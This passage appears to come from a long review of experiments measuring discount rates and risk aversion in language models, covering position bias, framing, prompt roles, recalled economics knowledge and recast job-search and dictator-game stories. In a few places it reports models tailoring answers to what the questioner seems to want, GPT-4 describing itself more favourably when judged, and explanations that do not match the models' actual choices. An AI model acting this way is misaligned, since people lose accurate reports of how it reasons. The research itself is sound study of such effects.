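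The order of the options affects a model's choice most when the model is nearly indifferent between them, which is where researchers measure a discount rate. Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and $106 in a year, and each extra dollar adds 1 to the log-odds of waiting (the natural logarithm of the odds). Suppose being listed first also adds 1.4 to an option's log-odds, close to the average for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in the portfolio study. If the immediate payment is always listed first, the model switches to waiting at $107.40 and seems to discount at 7.4% a year. If the later payment is always first, it switches at $104.60 and seems to discount at 4.6%. Using each order half the time brings the estimate back to 6%. The EconEvals patience test balanced the order in this way, so any position bias lowers its reliability scores but should not push its rates up or down.

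### Wording and written reasoning

To measure the effect of wording, Buchanan and Foster wrote the portfolio question in three ways and estimated each model's aversion to risk under each. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the value

V = μ − a × (σ² + μ²)

where a higher a means more aversion to risk. A chooser with an a of 0.0046 is indifferent between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%.

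| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 hardly changed between wordings. The larger Llama model would take the safer of those two portfolios under the first two wordings and the riskier one under the third. The smaller Llama model was the second most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models under the first wording, the least under the second and the most under the third. The 12 models differed by a factor of less than four in the original wording, so wording mattered more than the choice of model for the smaller Llama model. The language of the prompt also strongly affected how often GPT-4 chose to wait.

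Written reasoning increased the position bias in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with it. Dividing the bias by the weight each model gave to returns expresses it in percentage points of return. For the smaller Llama model, the first position was worth roughly 4.5 extra points without reasoning and 14 with it. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. The estimates of risk aversion changed by less than half, falling in two models and rising in two. Reasoning also has no consistent effect on patience. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for switching amounts, reasoning made Qwen3-4B less patient but made Qwen3-8B more patient on some questions.

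### Whether longer waits need larger premiums

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families ask for larger premiums when the wait is longer. The sooner payment was usually available today, and the later one came up to 180 days afterwards. The researchers fitted the choices to

P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁D + c₂m))

where D is the wait in days and m is the premium, so $12 instead of $10 gives an m of 0.2. The model waits half of the time when m = −(c₀ + c₁D)/c₂. With invented values of −1, −0.02 and 5 for the three coefficients, the required premium is 32% for 30 days and 92% for 180 days.

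For most of the models, the fitted premium did not rise steadily with the wait, and for Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, it fell. A model whose premium falls might turn down $110 in a month but accept $110 in six months, and no positive discount rate is consistent with both choices. Reasoning had made models more consistent in the paper's general tests of rational choice, so the problem seems to be specific to time.

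Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with and without reasoning. But the required premiums differed between the two settings, so the same model had two discounting schedules.

The amounts in this test are suited to measuring impatient choosers. Because the premiums are large for such short delays, someone who discounts at 5% a year would wait in every question except possibly the choice between $54 today and $55 in 180 days. A very patient model would therefore produce a nearly flat surface, which could look like a failure to weigh time. Such patience is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-4B's results, because its fitted surface slopes in the wrong direction.

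Some questions in the test also give the shorter delay in days and the longer one in weeks, and the analysis does not separate the two formats. People wait more often when they see a calendar date than the equivalent delay, so the format could matter for models as well.

### Payments that arrive too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer does not depend on patience. It used their choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts set a deadline for judging the results. With a three-year deadline, the ten-year payment comes too late to count, so any chooser should take the $20,000.

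In 47% to 53% of cases with deadlines of one to five years, Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would arrive after the deadline. The model was mostly following the order of the options rather than guessing. If each payment comes first equally often, a model that always picks the first option will choose the late payment exactly half the time. Raising the late payment to $500,000 or changing the labels made almost no difference.

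According to the main text, the same model kept a stable preference when the order changed and there was no deadline. This is hard to reconcile with an appendix that describes the model's choices without a deadline as sensitive to position. Even if the preference was stable, a model that ignored the dates and always took the larger sum would look just as stable.

Of the 30 models, only the leading commercial ones (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3) made the right choice in 95% to 100% of cases, taking the payment that could arrive by the deadline. The smaller Claude models seem to have used a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. A rule such as "take the early payment whenever there is a deadline" would give the right answer for deadlines of up to five years, but it would pass up $500,000 when the deadline was 20 years away and both payments could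 arrive in time. High coherence over a narrow range of deadlines therefore does not prove that a model compares dates.

### Framing effects in models and people

People's answers also change with how the choices are presented. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes research in which the influence of delay on human choice was "fragile" and shifted with superficial features of the context. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found that describing the rewards differently changed discounting in 25 of 26 experiments.

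A preprint on PsyArXiv, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, tested several of the known human effects on language models.

| Feature | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sums (magnitude effect) | More patient | Same effect |
| Losses instead of gains (sign effect) | Discount losses less | Same effect |
| Stating the zeros, as in "$5 today and $0 in two weeks" (hidden-zero effect) | More patient | Same effect |
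| Amounts such as $11.72 instead of $11.00 (decimal effect) | More patient | No effect |
| Shape of discounting | Hyperbolic | Exponential |

The preprint bases its explanation on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and phrases inside a model. Phrases with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and those for large sums of money were closer to those for words about delay and the future. A model might therefore be more likely to choose the later option when the sum is large because of this association, not because it weighs time against money. The similarity is only a correlation and does not prove that the association drives the choices. The preprint also argues that models were not simply repeating published findings, because they did not show the decimal effect or hyperbolic discounting. But the exponential shape is not a stable result, since Mazeika and colleagues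 found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely.

*Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* distinguishes the magnitude effect, in which the sums change, from the hidden-zero effect, in which the decision stays the same. The magnitude effect is compatible with a stable preference, because a chooser could consistently apply a lower discount rate to larger sums, and a researcher could then report a rate for each size. But a chooser who becomes more patient because the question mentions a zero is inconsistent, since the decision has not changed.

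In people, the hidden-zero effect is reliable but small. *Stuck in Time* found that stating the zeros explained 1.3% of the variation in people's discounting of future gains and 2.0% for future losses. The magnitude effect also depends partly on presentation. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* found that it weakened when the options emphasised relative differences. The preprint's abstract gives no effect sizes for models, so people and models can be compared only on the direction of the effects.

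More capable models may be at least as prone to these effects. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to document human biases, and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. A newer model could therefore be better at ruling out impossible options and still share people's sensitivity to framing.

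### Instructions and roles

Mazyaki and colleagues varied the model's instructions to see how much its choices would change. They adapted a protocol for people into eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 cents, one cent at a time. The model had to name the first question in which it would choose the later payment, and the researchers converted its answer into a discount factor for the three weeks between the payments.

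The manipulability score is the average discount factor when the prompt asks the model to be future-oriented, minus the average when it asks the model to be present-oriented. The maximum score is 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to this. GPT-4o discounted more when told to be future-oriented, the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

A model with a stable preference can still score high, because the instruction changes the objective and a model that follows it should change its answers. A low score doesn't establish stability either, because an average can hide scatter in the answers. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were scattered even when the question stayed the same.

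The list is also too coarse to measure ordinary patience. A three-week factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 143% a year. Anyone with a lower positive rate would switch at the second question, where the choice is between 19 cents and 20 cents. A model that discounted at 5% a year could not look more patient if told to think of the future. Small differences in the answers imply large differences in the rate. When the researchers repeated the question, Qwen switched at question 4 instead of question 5, so the premium it required for three weeks fell from 18–25% to 11–18%.

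None of the models changed its answers when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Real people do differ between countries, as Americans and Japanese did on the Kirby questionnaire. Ignoring the country may be a mistake for a model that is supposed to imitate people, but it would be a sign of stability in a model choosing on its own behalf. Mazyaki and colleagues promise a comparison with human decision-makers but give no figures for them, so their paper does not show how much the same instructions would change people's answers.

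### Which instabilities defeat a claim of preference

A claim that a model has a time preference fails if the model doesn't respond to time and money in the right direction. Qwen3-4B asked for smaller premiums for longer waits and chose payments that could not arrive before the deadline. Averaging more such answers would not show a trade-off between time and money. The same is true of a model whose answers to one question are scattered across the whole range.

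Position bias is less serious if it appears only when the options are nearly equal. Researchers can cancel most of it by presenting the options in both orders, although the estimate becomes less precise. They should compare the variation across wordings with the differences they want to detect. In the portfolio study, Gemma 4's risk aversion varied by about 13% across wordings, which is small enough to distinguish the model from many others. The smaller Llama model's estimate varied 60-fold, so a comparison based on any one wording would be meaningless.

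Framing effects mostly limit how widely a claim about a model's time preference applies. Economists still speak of human time preference even though people's discount rates depend on the size of the sums and how a question describes them. A model's discount rate can likewise hold for one range of amounts and one form of question. Different roles and reasoning settings also need separate estimates of the rate.

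An estimate also applies only to one version of a model. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model further to follow a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices on new portfolios closely matched the target. The training raised its reflexivity score from 0.84 to about 0.99. Developers may therefore be able to make a preference more stable, but later training could also replace it.

The leading models mostly avoid the failures that would rule out a time preference. They usually reject payments that would miss a deadline, and in the EconEvals test several applied nearly the same interest rate at every delay. It is reasonable to treat these models' measured rates as stable within a given type of question, though the models could be getting those rates from a textbook.

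## How knowledge of economics gets into the answers

Knowledge of economics can affect a model's choice in at least four ways, some of which make the model look more patient and others less. The model can recognise the problem and apply its optimal rule, repeat what people usually do, use a familiar number such as a market interest rate, or give the answer the questioner seems to want.

The table shows the answers each route would lead to in two tests. In the eight-question list from Mazyaki and colleagues, a model looks more patient if it switches earlier to choosing 20 cents in four weeks. In the worked job-search example, it looks more patient if its threshold is higher.

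| Route | 20-cent list | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | Switch at question 2 | Threshold of $114 |
| Typical human behaviour | Switch at about question 5 | Lower threshold |
| Familiar number | Question 2, with a 5% market rate | $107, with a textbook δ of 0.95 |
| The questioner's wishes | Either direction | Either direction |

Question 5 is based on the human benchmark of k = 0.013 a day. At that rate, 16 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks are both worth about 14.7 cents today.

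### Applying the optimal rule

Many of the models that Cook and colleagues tried recognised McCall's problem, but to solve it they still needed a value for δ, which his solution takes as given. They could have set δ at 1, as the instruction to maximise lifetime income implies, or used a value from a textbook. Both values would be higher than most of the averages that Cook and colleagues found, so the models probably did not apply the solution correctly.

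The 20-cent list is a clearer case. One model switched at question 2, the most patient answer possible for anyone who discounts at all. Its explanation contained a present-value formula and described the choice as logical for a "rational agent". It also included the remark that most people would not think one extra cent worth a three-week wait. The model could therefore draw on both the rule and the human pattern, and its justification for the answer was the rule.

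Models can also misidentify a game. Cook and colleagues cite *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) as evidence that advanced models often recognise a game and recall the correct strategy, but the study's results are more mixed. Lorè and Heydari had three models play four games in which each player either cooperates or defects, using five cover stories and running each combination 300 times. In the few cases where they also asked for reasons, GPT-4 tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

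One of those games was a stag hunt, in which each player earned 10 points if both cooperated but only 5 for defecting against a cooperator. GPT-4 called it a classic prisoner's dilemma, said defection was each player's best choice, and then cooperated. Over the full set of runs, it mostly cooperated when mutual cooperation earned more than defecting against a cooperator and mostly defected when it earned less, except when the cover story involved friends. Its choices matched the payoffs better than its labels did. The explanations are only anecdotes, but they show that a model can name a problem and still make a choice that doesn't follow from that name.

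### Recalling how people choose

In the explanation that cited David Laibson on hyperbolic discounting, DeepSeek also wrote that it had estimated a discount rate "commonly observed in such experiments". It switched at question 7, a less patient response than the human benchmark.

Other models that appealed to typical human behaviour switched at questions 3, 5 and 6, so the premiums they required for a three-week wait ranged from 11% to 33%, compared with DeepSeek's 43%. The literature on impatience may have shifted all of these answers in the same direction, but the models did not take a common figure from it.

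Two models can recognise the same game and still answer differently, with one following economic theory and the other following findings about how people play. Cook and colleagues asked models to divide a pot of money with another player. If the other player rejected the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so a selfish player should offer nothing. In the better-known ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, and people usually offer close to half.

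Phi 4 offered 40% in one response and cited the finding that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 offered zero or close to it, following that game's theoretical solution, in which the other player would rather accept something than nothing. Neither explanation applied to the game the models were playing, where acceptance did not matter.

### Falling back on a familiar number

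A question that involves money and dates can be enough to make a model use a familiar interest rate, even if the model doesn't recognise the experiment. This pulls the measured discount rate towards that interest rate, so a model that used a savings rate of 5% would look more patient than most people. A number from the wrong context could make it look less patient. For example, if a model applied a textbook discount factor (δ) of 0.95, meant for much longer periods, to each day of a job search, it would value a dollar 30 days away at about 21 cents.

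The evidence for this route in time preference is indirect. The low rates in the EconEvals patience test are consistent with models recalling a market return, but none of the explanations that Mazyaki and colleagues published mentions a market interest rate. Gemini appealed to the time value of money but required a 33% return for waiting three weeks. At 5% a year, the return for three weeks is only about 0.3%, so Gemini would have switched at question 2 if it had applied the principle at that rate.

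Leaving a number out of a prompt can change an experiment's result. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked 43 models to choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. A $15 minimum wage raised the hourly wage of the chosen worker by $1.31 on average. When the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage for the job, the effect rose to $1.98. Horton and colleagues suggest that, without this information, the models inferred a typical wage from the wages the applicants asked for. If models also infer a bank interest rate when the prompt doesn't give one, that rate could affect every choice between dated payments.

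### Guessing what the questioner wants

Experimental economists worry about demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and act on the guess. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in language models playing the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. When the researchers included three example answers with reasons, the models' answers clustered around those examples, whether the examples were high or low. Gao and colleagues concluded that the examples had served as cues to the expected answer and had not taught the models to reason like people.

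The 20-cent list might give a similar cue, because a model that sees all eight questions at once could infer that the researcher expects a switch somewhere in the middle. DeepSeek's explanation gave questions 4 to 7 as the range where people usually switch. The EconEvals test avoids this cue because each prompt contains only one pair of payments.

Answer formats may also reveal the purpose of a test. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, suggest that multiple-choice questions can activate memorised text or let a model infer what the experiment is about. They gave four models five decisions from well-known games, first with free numerical answers and then with 21 options. The change significantly altered the average answer in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. The models could have been guessing the purpose, but a list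 of options can also change answers for other reasons.

The direction of this effect depends on what the model infers the questioner wants. Cook and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was judging it. A model that treats patience as the respectable answer would choose to wait more often, while one that treats the question as a demonstration of human bias might give the biased answer.

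### What a model's reasons can reveal

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can influence the choice, but many published explanations come after the answer. Mazyaki and colleagues, for example, asked for reasons only after the models had given a number, so each explanation was new text written to fit that number.

The arithmetic and theory that DeepSeek cited do not lead to its answer, question 7. It described the step from 14 cents to 20 as an increase of about 30%, but the increase is 43%; the fall from 20 to 14 is 30%. It also cited hyperbolic discounting, which implies more patience when both payments are in the future, as they were here. DeepSeek may have produced this explanation after choosing the answer.

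Gao and colleagues found a more direct conflict between GPT-4's stated reasons and its behaviour. GPT-4 attributed its request for 19 shekels to loss aversion, meaning that it did not want to give up guaranteed money by asking for less. But it gave the same answers in another version of the game, where every request below 20 carries the same fixed cost and loss aversion is therefore no reason to prefer 19 to a lower request.

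A model can recognise McCall's problem without saying so in its stated reasons. If a prompt allows only a letter or a "yes", the model cannot mention McCall. Even in a long trace, a learned association could affect the answer without appearing in the text. A trace that names McCall shows that the model has connected the prompt with his problem, but not that the connection changed the answer.

### The knowledge effect as a comparison

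The knowledge effect is a difference between two measurements of the same model, facing the same decision structure:

knowledge effect = δ with recognition − δ without recognition

As an invented example, suppose a model sets a threshold of $107 when it recognises McCall's problem and $90 when it does not. These thresholds correspond to δ values of 0.95 and 0.72, so the knowledge effect is +0.23. A negative effect would mean that recognising the problem made the model look less patient.

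A single answer cannot show whether recognising the problem changed a model's response, because nobody sees what the model would have answered otherwise. Researchers can run the model many times, but they still need to compare its answers with those it gives to a version it does not recognise, such as a recast prompt. They also need to check that recasting the prompt changed whether the model recognises the problem.

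Average answers can hide the effect of recognising the experiment. For example, a model might always switch at question 4 of the 20-cent list when it does not recognise the experiment. When it does, it might apply the present-value rule in half of the runs, switching at question 2, and imitate people in the other half, switching at question 6. The average would be question 4 in both conditions, even though recognition changed every answer. Researchers therefore need to compare the full distribution of answers.

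The comparison also misses economics knowledge that a model uses without recognising the question. If a model applies a textbook rate of 5% to every dated payment, the measured knowledge effect is zero, even though its answers depend on that knowledge.

Gao and colleagues came close to this comparison by adding knowledge. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the paper that introduced the 11–20 game, and the models' answers moved towards the human results, though a significant difference remained. The paper may have given the models information about how people play, or a cue to the answers the researchers wanted. In their work on patience, Cook and colleagues did not try to separate knowledge from preference. They tentatively attribute the difference in results between their job-search prompt and its recast versions to knowledge. If they are right, knowledge made most models more patient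 but made OLMo 2 and Phi 4 less patient.

### Does recall spoil the evidence?

In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Horton and colleagues argue that memorisation is harmful only when it is shallow. In their example, a weak student of game theory memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cannot adapt when the payoffs change, while a better student memorises the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to a new game. They think language models often resemble the better student. They also defend performativity, in which a model behaves as published theories predict, arguing that if a theory describes people correctly, a model that acts it out simulates them better.

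By their standard, a model with shallow recall of research on discounting would reproduce the finding that people are impatient. A model with a deeper grasp would also predict that people become more patient when both payments are delayed, an effect that DeepSeek's explanation left out.

Horton and colleagues do not attribute all of models' human-like behaviour to recalled research, because models have also read ordinary writing in which people bargain, shop and weigh up job offers. To distinguish these sources, they repeated with models an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, who had found that people make much the same mistakes when valuing gambles as when valuing equally complex options that carry no risk. The more capable models usually valued both correctly, but when told that they were "very bad at math", they made the typical human errors in both.

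Horton and colleagues found no well-established result linking poor mathematical ability to this pattern, so they think the models learned it from ordinary text. That is plausible, but telling a model to be bad at mathematics also encourages it to make mistakes, and it could learn which mistakes to make from the research on gambles. Horton and colleagues accept that only human data can show how people behave.

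Gao and colleagues are much more sceptical, and suspect that models may succeed in classic games by repeating training data. The models they tested could usually reproduce the instructions of the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. In the 11–20 game, most of the models asked for 19 or 20 shekels, while people typically asked for 17, which takes two more steps of reasoning about the other player than asking for 19. The two games differ in other ways, so the contrast does not prove that the models were repeating training data.

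Recalled answers are weakest as evidence about people when they agree with a published result. If DeepSeek repeats Laibson's conclusions a thousand times, it adds nothing to the evidence for them, because its answers depend on the work they appear to confirm. Horton and colleagues concede that memorised results can make an unreliable simulation look robust. They see simulations mainly as a way to develop hypotheses before testing them on people. Recall is less of a problem for that use, and a model that has learned from good research may suggest better hypotheses.

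### Is there a preference beneath the knowledge?

Cook and colleagues deny that language models want anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may have no utility function of their own, because developers set their objective during training. One could go further and argue that all of a model's dispositions come from text and training, so removing the knowledge would leave no preference to find.

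Before training, a network has no meaningful preference between $100 now and $120 in a year. But training provides more than knowledge of economics. A model could also become impatient because users rewarded quick answers, or patient because its training text includes many stories in which waiting turns out well. These tendencies could affect its choices when it does not recognise an economics problem. Cook and colleagues themselves refer to a "latent" patience that knowledge of McCall may raise or lower.

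Saying that a preference lies beneath a model's knowledge of economics means only that the preference remains when the model does not recognise the problem. The preference is not necessarily more genuine than the choices the model makes when it does recognise the problem.

### What matters for each use

A model used to simulate people should be judged by how closely its answers match what people do. Recalling findings about human behaviour can help, while applying an optimal rule will often make the simulated people too patient. Horton and colleagues' defence of memorisation is convincing for this use if the model also predicts how people behave in new situations. Matching the results of a famous experiment is weak evidence that it will. The objection that models have no preferences of their own matters little here, because a model can simulate people's preferences accurately without sharing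 them.

Someone who wants to predict a deployed agent does not need its answers to be evidence about people, and should leave the effect of its economics knowledge in the measurement. If the agent recognises a choice between supplier contracts as a present-value problem and applies the right formula, that is part of how it will behave. The test can mislead, though, if the agent recognises the problem more often there than at work. In the invented job-search example, the threshold is $107 in a test where the agent always recognises the problem. If it recognises only one real case in ten, its average threshold at work will be about $91.70.

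To describe the model itself, researchers should report the discount rates implied by its choices both when it recognises a finance problem and when it does not. If the two rates are the same, researchers can attribute that rate to the model more broadly. If they differ, for example 5% with recognition and 30% without, neither is the model's true preference, and an accurate description would include both.

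## Telling the same problem as a different story

A recast prompt keeps the payoffs, probabilities and timing of a problem but changes its story. If a model recognises McCall's problem when it reads about an unemployed worker but not when it reads about an investor, comparing its δ in the two stories might measure the knowledge effect. This works only if both stories describe the same problem and recognition is the only reason the model's choices differ between them. Cook and colleagues wrote two recast versions of their job search, and neither fully meets these conditions.

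### One job search, three stories

The recast versions use a setting from research on simulated markets. In one, the model has a good to sell. In the other, it owns a financial asset that pays a dividend, and buyers offer a stream of payments for the asset.

| | Job seeker | Seller of a good | Owner of an asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income while waiting | Benefit b every day | Score of b every period, called a reserve price | Dividend b every period |
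| Income after accepting | Wage w every day | Score of w every period | Payment w every period |
| Timing of offers | One a day | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Size of future offers | Normal distribution with a given mean and spread | Mean and spread of previous rounds only | Normal distribution with a given mean and spread |
| Ending, with chance p | The worker dies | The game ends | The market collapses |
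| Objective | Maximise lifetime income | None given, but the final score is based on the total | Accumulate as much money as possible |

In every version, the model receives b until it accepts an offer and then w until the process ends, but only the job story contains everything needed to work out the best threshold.

Neither trading story specifies how often offers arrive. Waiting is worth less if the next offer may take several periods to come. If an offer arrives in each period with probability q, the equation for the threshold becomes

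w* − b = [qs/(1 − s)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

where s is δ(1 − p), as before. Suppose a model has a δ of 0.82 in every story and p is 0.05, but the model assumes that an asset attracts an offer in only one period out of three. A researcher who assumes an offer every period would calculate a δ of 0.57 from its threshold. The model would look much less patient as an investor than as a job seeker, although its patience had not changed.

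The seller's story has other problems. It describes the offers in previous rounds but doesn't specify that future ones will be similar. It also calls b a "reserve price", which in ordinary trading means the lowest price a seller will accept. A model that took the term literally would accept anything above b, and the formula would give it a δ near zero. A seller also usually receives the price of a good once, but this one receives it in every period until the game ends.

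### How the stories changed δ

Cook and colleagues report the effect of each story relative to the asset story, holding the benefit, the offers and the chance of ending constant. The table shows the values of δ predicted from these effects when the other details are set to their averages and the benefit is below the mean offer.

| Model | Asset | Seller | Job | Job minus asset | Job minus seller |
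|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.82 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.64 | +0.46 | +0.41 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.47 | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | no estimate | 0.44 | −0.52 | no estimate |

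Four of the seven models looked more patient as job seekers than as asset owners, two looked less patient, and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus showed no difference. Cook and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to knowledge of McCall's work, though they say other interpretations are possible. On their account, this knowledge would have made Phi 4 and OLMo 2 less patient and the others more patient.

The seller's story is a problem for this reading. If knowledge of McCall lowered Phi 4's δ in the job story, its δ should have been clearly higher in both trading stories. It was much higher in the asset story but only slightly higher in the seller's story. The supposed knowledge effect is therefore −0.38 when measured against the asset story and −0.05 against the seller's story. For Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, it is zero or +0.17, depending on the story used for comparison. The reading fits Gemma 3 and Mistral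 Small 3.1 better, since their δ was nearly the same in both trading stories and much higher in the job story.

It is also unclear how much the disguises reduced the models' recognition of McCall's problem. Cook and colleagues do not report how often the models still recognised it in the trading stories, and readers cannot tell from the yes-or-no answers that the prompts required.

### What else changes with the story

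The process ends when the worker dies in one story and when the market collapses in another. The prompts give the same kind of probability for both, but a model may treat them differently. If Gemma 3's δ were 0.82 in both stories, it would have to treat a 5% chance of collapse as about 33% to appear to have a δ of 0.58 as an asset owner. That would be a large distortion, but the models seem to have responded little to the stated probability. Although a higher chance of ending should lower the threshold, for seven of the eight models the threshold moved by less than $2 for each standard deviation of this chance, and OLMo 2's rose by about $6. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the probability, because an impatient worker's threshold should not move much either. If they did ignore it, the words "die" and "collapse" could have mattered more than the percentage.

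Jobs and trades also come with different norms. A model could have learned from ordinary writing that an unemployed person should take any decent job, that workers should hold out for what they are worth, or that investors should value a steady dividend. Learning these norms requires no knowledge of McCall, and they could move δ in either direction.

There is good evidence that a story can change a model's choices even when there is no famous problem to recognise. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion, all with the same stages and types of action. Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten personas. The models talked to people most in the outbreak story, read documents most in the computer story and ran tests most in the theft story. The story explained 5 to 31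 times as much of the variation in these actions as the persona did.

For two of the three models, more talking in the medical story and more testing in the detective story were associated with less success, so these habits were not useful adaptations to each setting. The games involve no wages or delays, so the size of the effect may not carry over to patience. But a model that follows the conventions of a medical drama could also follow those of a job hunt.

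How much the story matters depends on the type of problem. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven well-known economic tasks, keeping each task's payoffs the same. They used some versions to fit a rule that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then tested the rule on a version they had held back. They measured the gap between this rule and one fitted directly to the held-back version, where zero means the two did equally well by any standard. The average gap was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for the beauty contest, but 0.53 for the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another.

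Changing the story therefore need not change the choices much. Stories mattered most in tasks where fairness or trust could play a part, and least in the most numerical task. A job search is mostly numerical but also involves social expectations about work, so the effect of that story could fall anywhere in this range. All seven tasks are famous, and some of the 40 versions may have been easier to recognise than others, so the differences could reflect prior knowledge of the tasks as well as social norms.

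Some models may have understood one story better than another. The job story is the most complete and familiar, which could be why most models came closer in that story to the perfect patience its objective implies. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions for complex tasks, as in experiments with people, but the prompts Cook and colleagues published contain none. A researcher could ask how often offers arrive, what the model receives if it refuses one, and how long an accepted payment lasts. Comparing δ only where the model answers correctly in every story would remove many misunderstandings. The researcher should ask these questions in a separate conversation, because a quiz before the choice could make the task look more like an economics exam.

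The experiments that drop out before estimation also differ between stories. Mistral Small 3.2's average threshold was about $11 higher in the seller's story than in the asset story, yet its δ was 0.18 lower. In any single scenario, a higher threshold means a higher δ, so the reversal must come from the experiments that dropped out or from averaging across different scenarios.

The worked job-search example shows how dropping out can do this. Suppose a model's threshold in the asset story is $55 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $77.50, while in the seller's story it is always $80. The seller's story has the higher average. But no δ explains the $55 thresholds, because they are below the $60 benefit, so they drop out. That leaves only the $100 thresholds in the asset story, which give a δ of 0.88, compared with 0.51 in the seller's story.

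This problem probably does not explain the main differences between the job and asset stories. For the six models whose δ changed, the reservation wage moved in the same direction as δ. Gemma 3's was about $15 higher in the job story, Mistral Small 3.1's was $42 higher, and Phi 4's was $21 lower. The evidence is weakest for OLMo 2, whose δ changed the most (−0.52) but which had the least data.

The story clearly changes how these models choose. But the comparison cannot show how much of the change comes from recognising McCall, because the story may also change risk, norms and comprehension.

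### The dictator game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also recast their dictator game, in which a selfish player offers nothing because they keep the whole pot if the other player refuses.

In the recast version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the share given away, and the trader earns the most by offering no discount.

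OLMo 2 advised giving away about 53% in the original game but less than 10% in the currency trade. Cook and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and concluded that the disguise worked at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature on such games. They do not report how many responses mentioned that literature in each version.

The recipient changed too. Experiments have found that people give less when they are more socially distant from the recipient, for instance when both are anonymous. Cook and colleagues deliberately increased that distance. A model that had never read about the dictator game might also be more generous to another player than to a financial institution. The wording of the task also encourages more giving in the original game, because its players must divide a pot, while the trader merely has the option of a discount.

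Another of the recast versions is a small test of social distance. The user has returned from Japan with yen and can sell them at a discount to either a best friend or an acquaintance. For each of the five models with published results, the average discount differed by about two percentage points or less between the two buyers. Both buyers are people the user knows, so the test doesn't show whether the discount would change if the buyer were an institution.

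For some models, the role assigned in the prompt could explain the result even if the disguise had no effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it played the dictator game itself and advised another player to offer about 1%. Its offers fell to zero in the currency stories, but it was also giving advice in those stories, so the fair comparison is with the roughly 1% it advised in the original game.

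Disguising the game did not always make the models more selfish. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the original game but proposed a reduction of about 13% when the story was about a landlord setting a tenant's rent. Real landlords may have good reasons to keep a tenant happy, and those reasons may have influenced the model's answer. Another version was told from the tenant's point of view, and the model had to predict how large a reduction the landlord would offer. Because it called for a prediction, this version did not have the same structure as the original decision.

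A researcher could separate recognition from social distance by writing two more versions, a plainly described dictator game with an anonymous company as the recipient and the currency trade with a best friend as the buyer. Social distance would be the better explanation if the offers depended mainly on the recipient, and recognition would be the better one if they depended mainly on whether the prompt looked like the dictator game.

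### Crossing the story with the problem

The same approach would improve the test of patience. The researcher needs a second stopping problem that is as similar as possible to McCall's but that few people have written about. In McCall's problem, every offer comes from the same distribution. In the obscure one, every third offer might come from a better distribution. The researcher tells each problem as a job search and as an asset sale, then calculates δ in all four versions. These results are invented:

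| | Asset wording | Job wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
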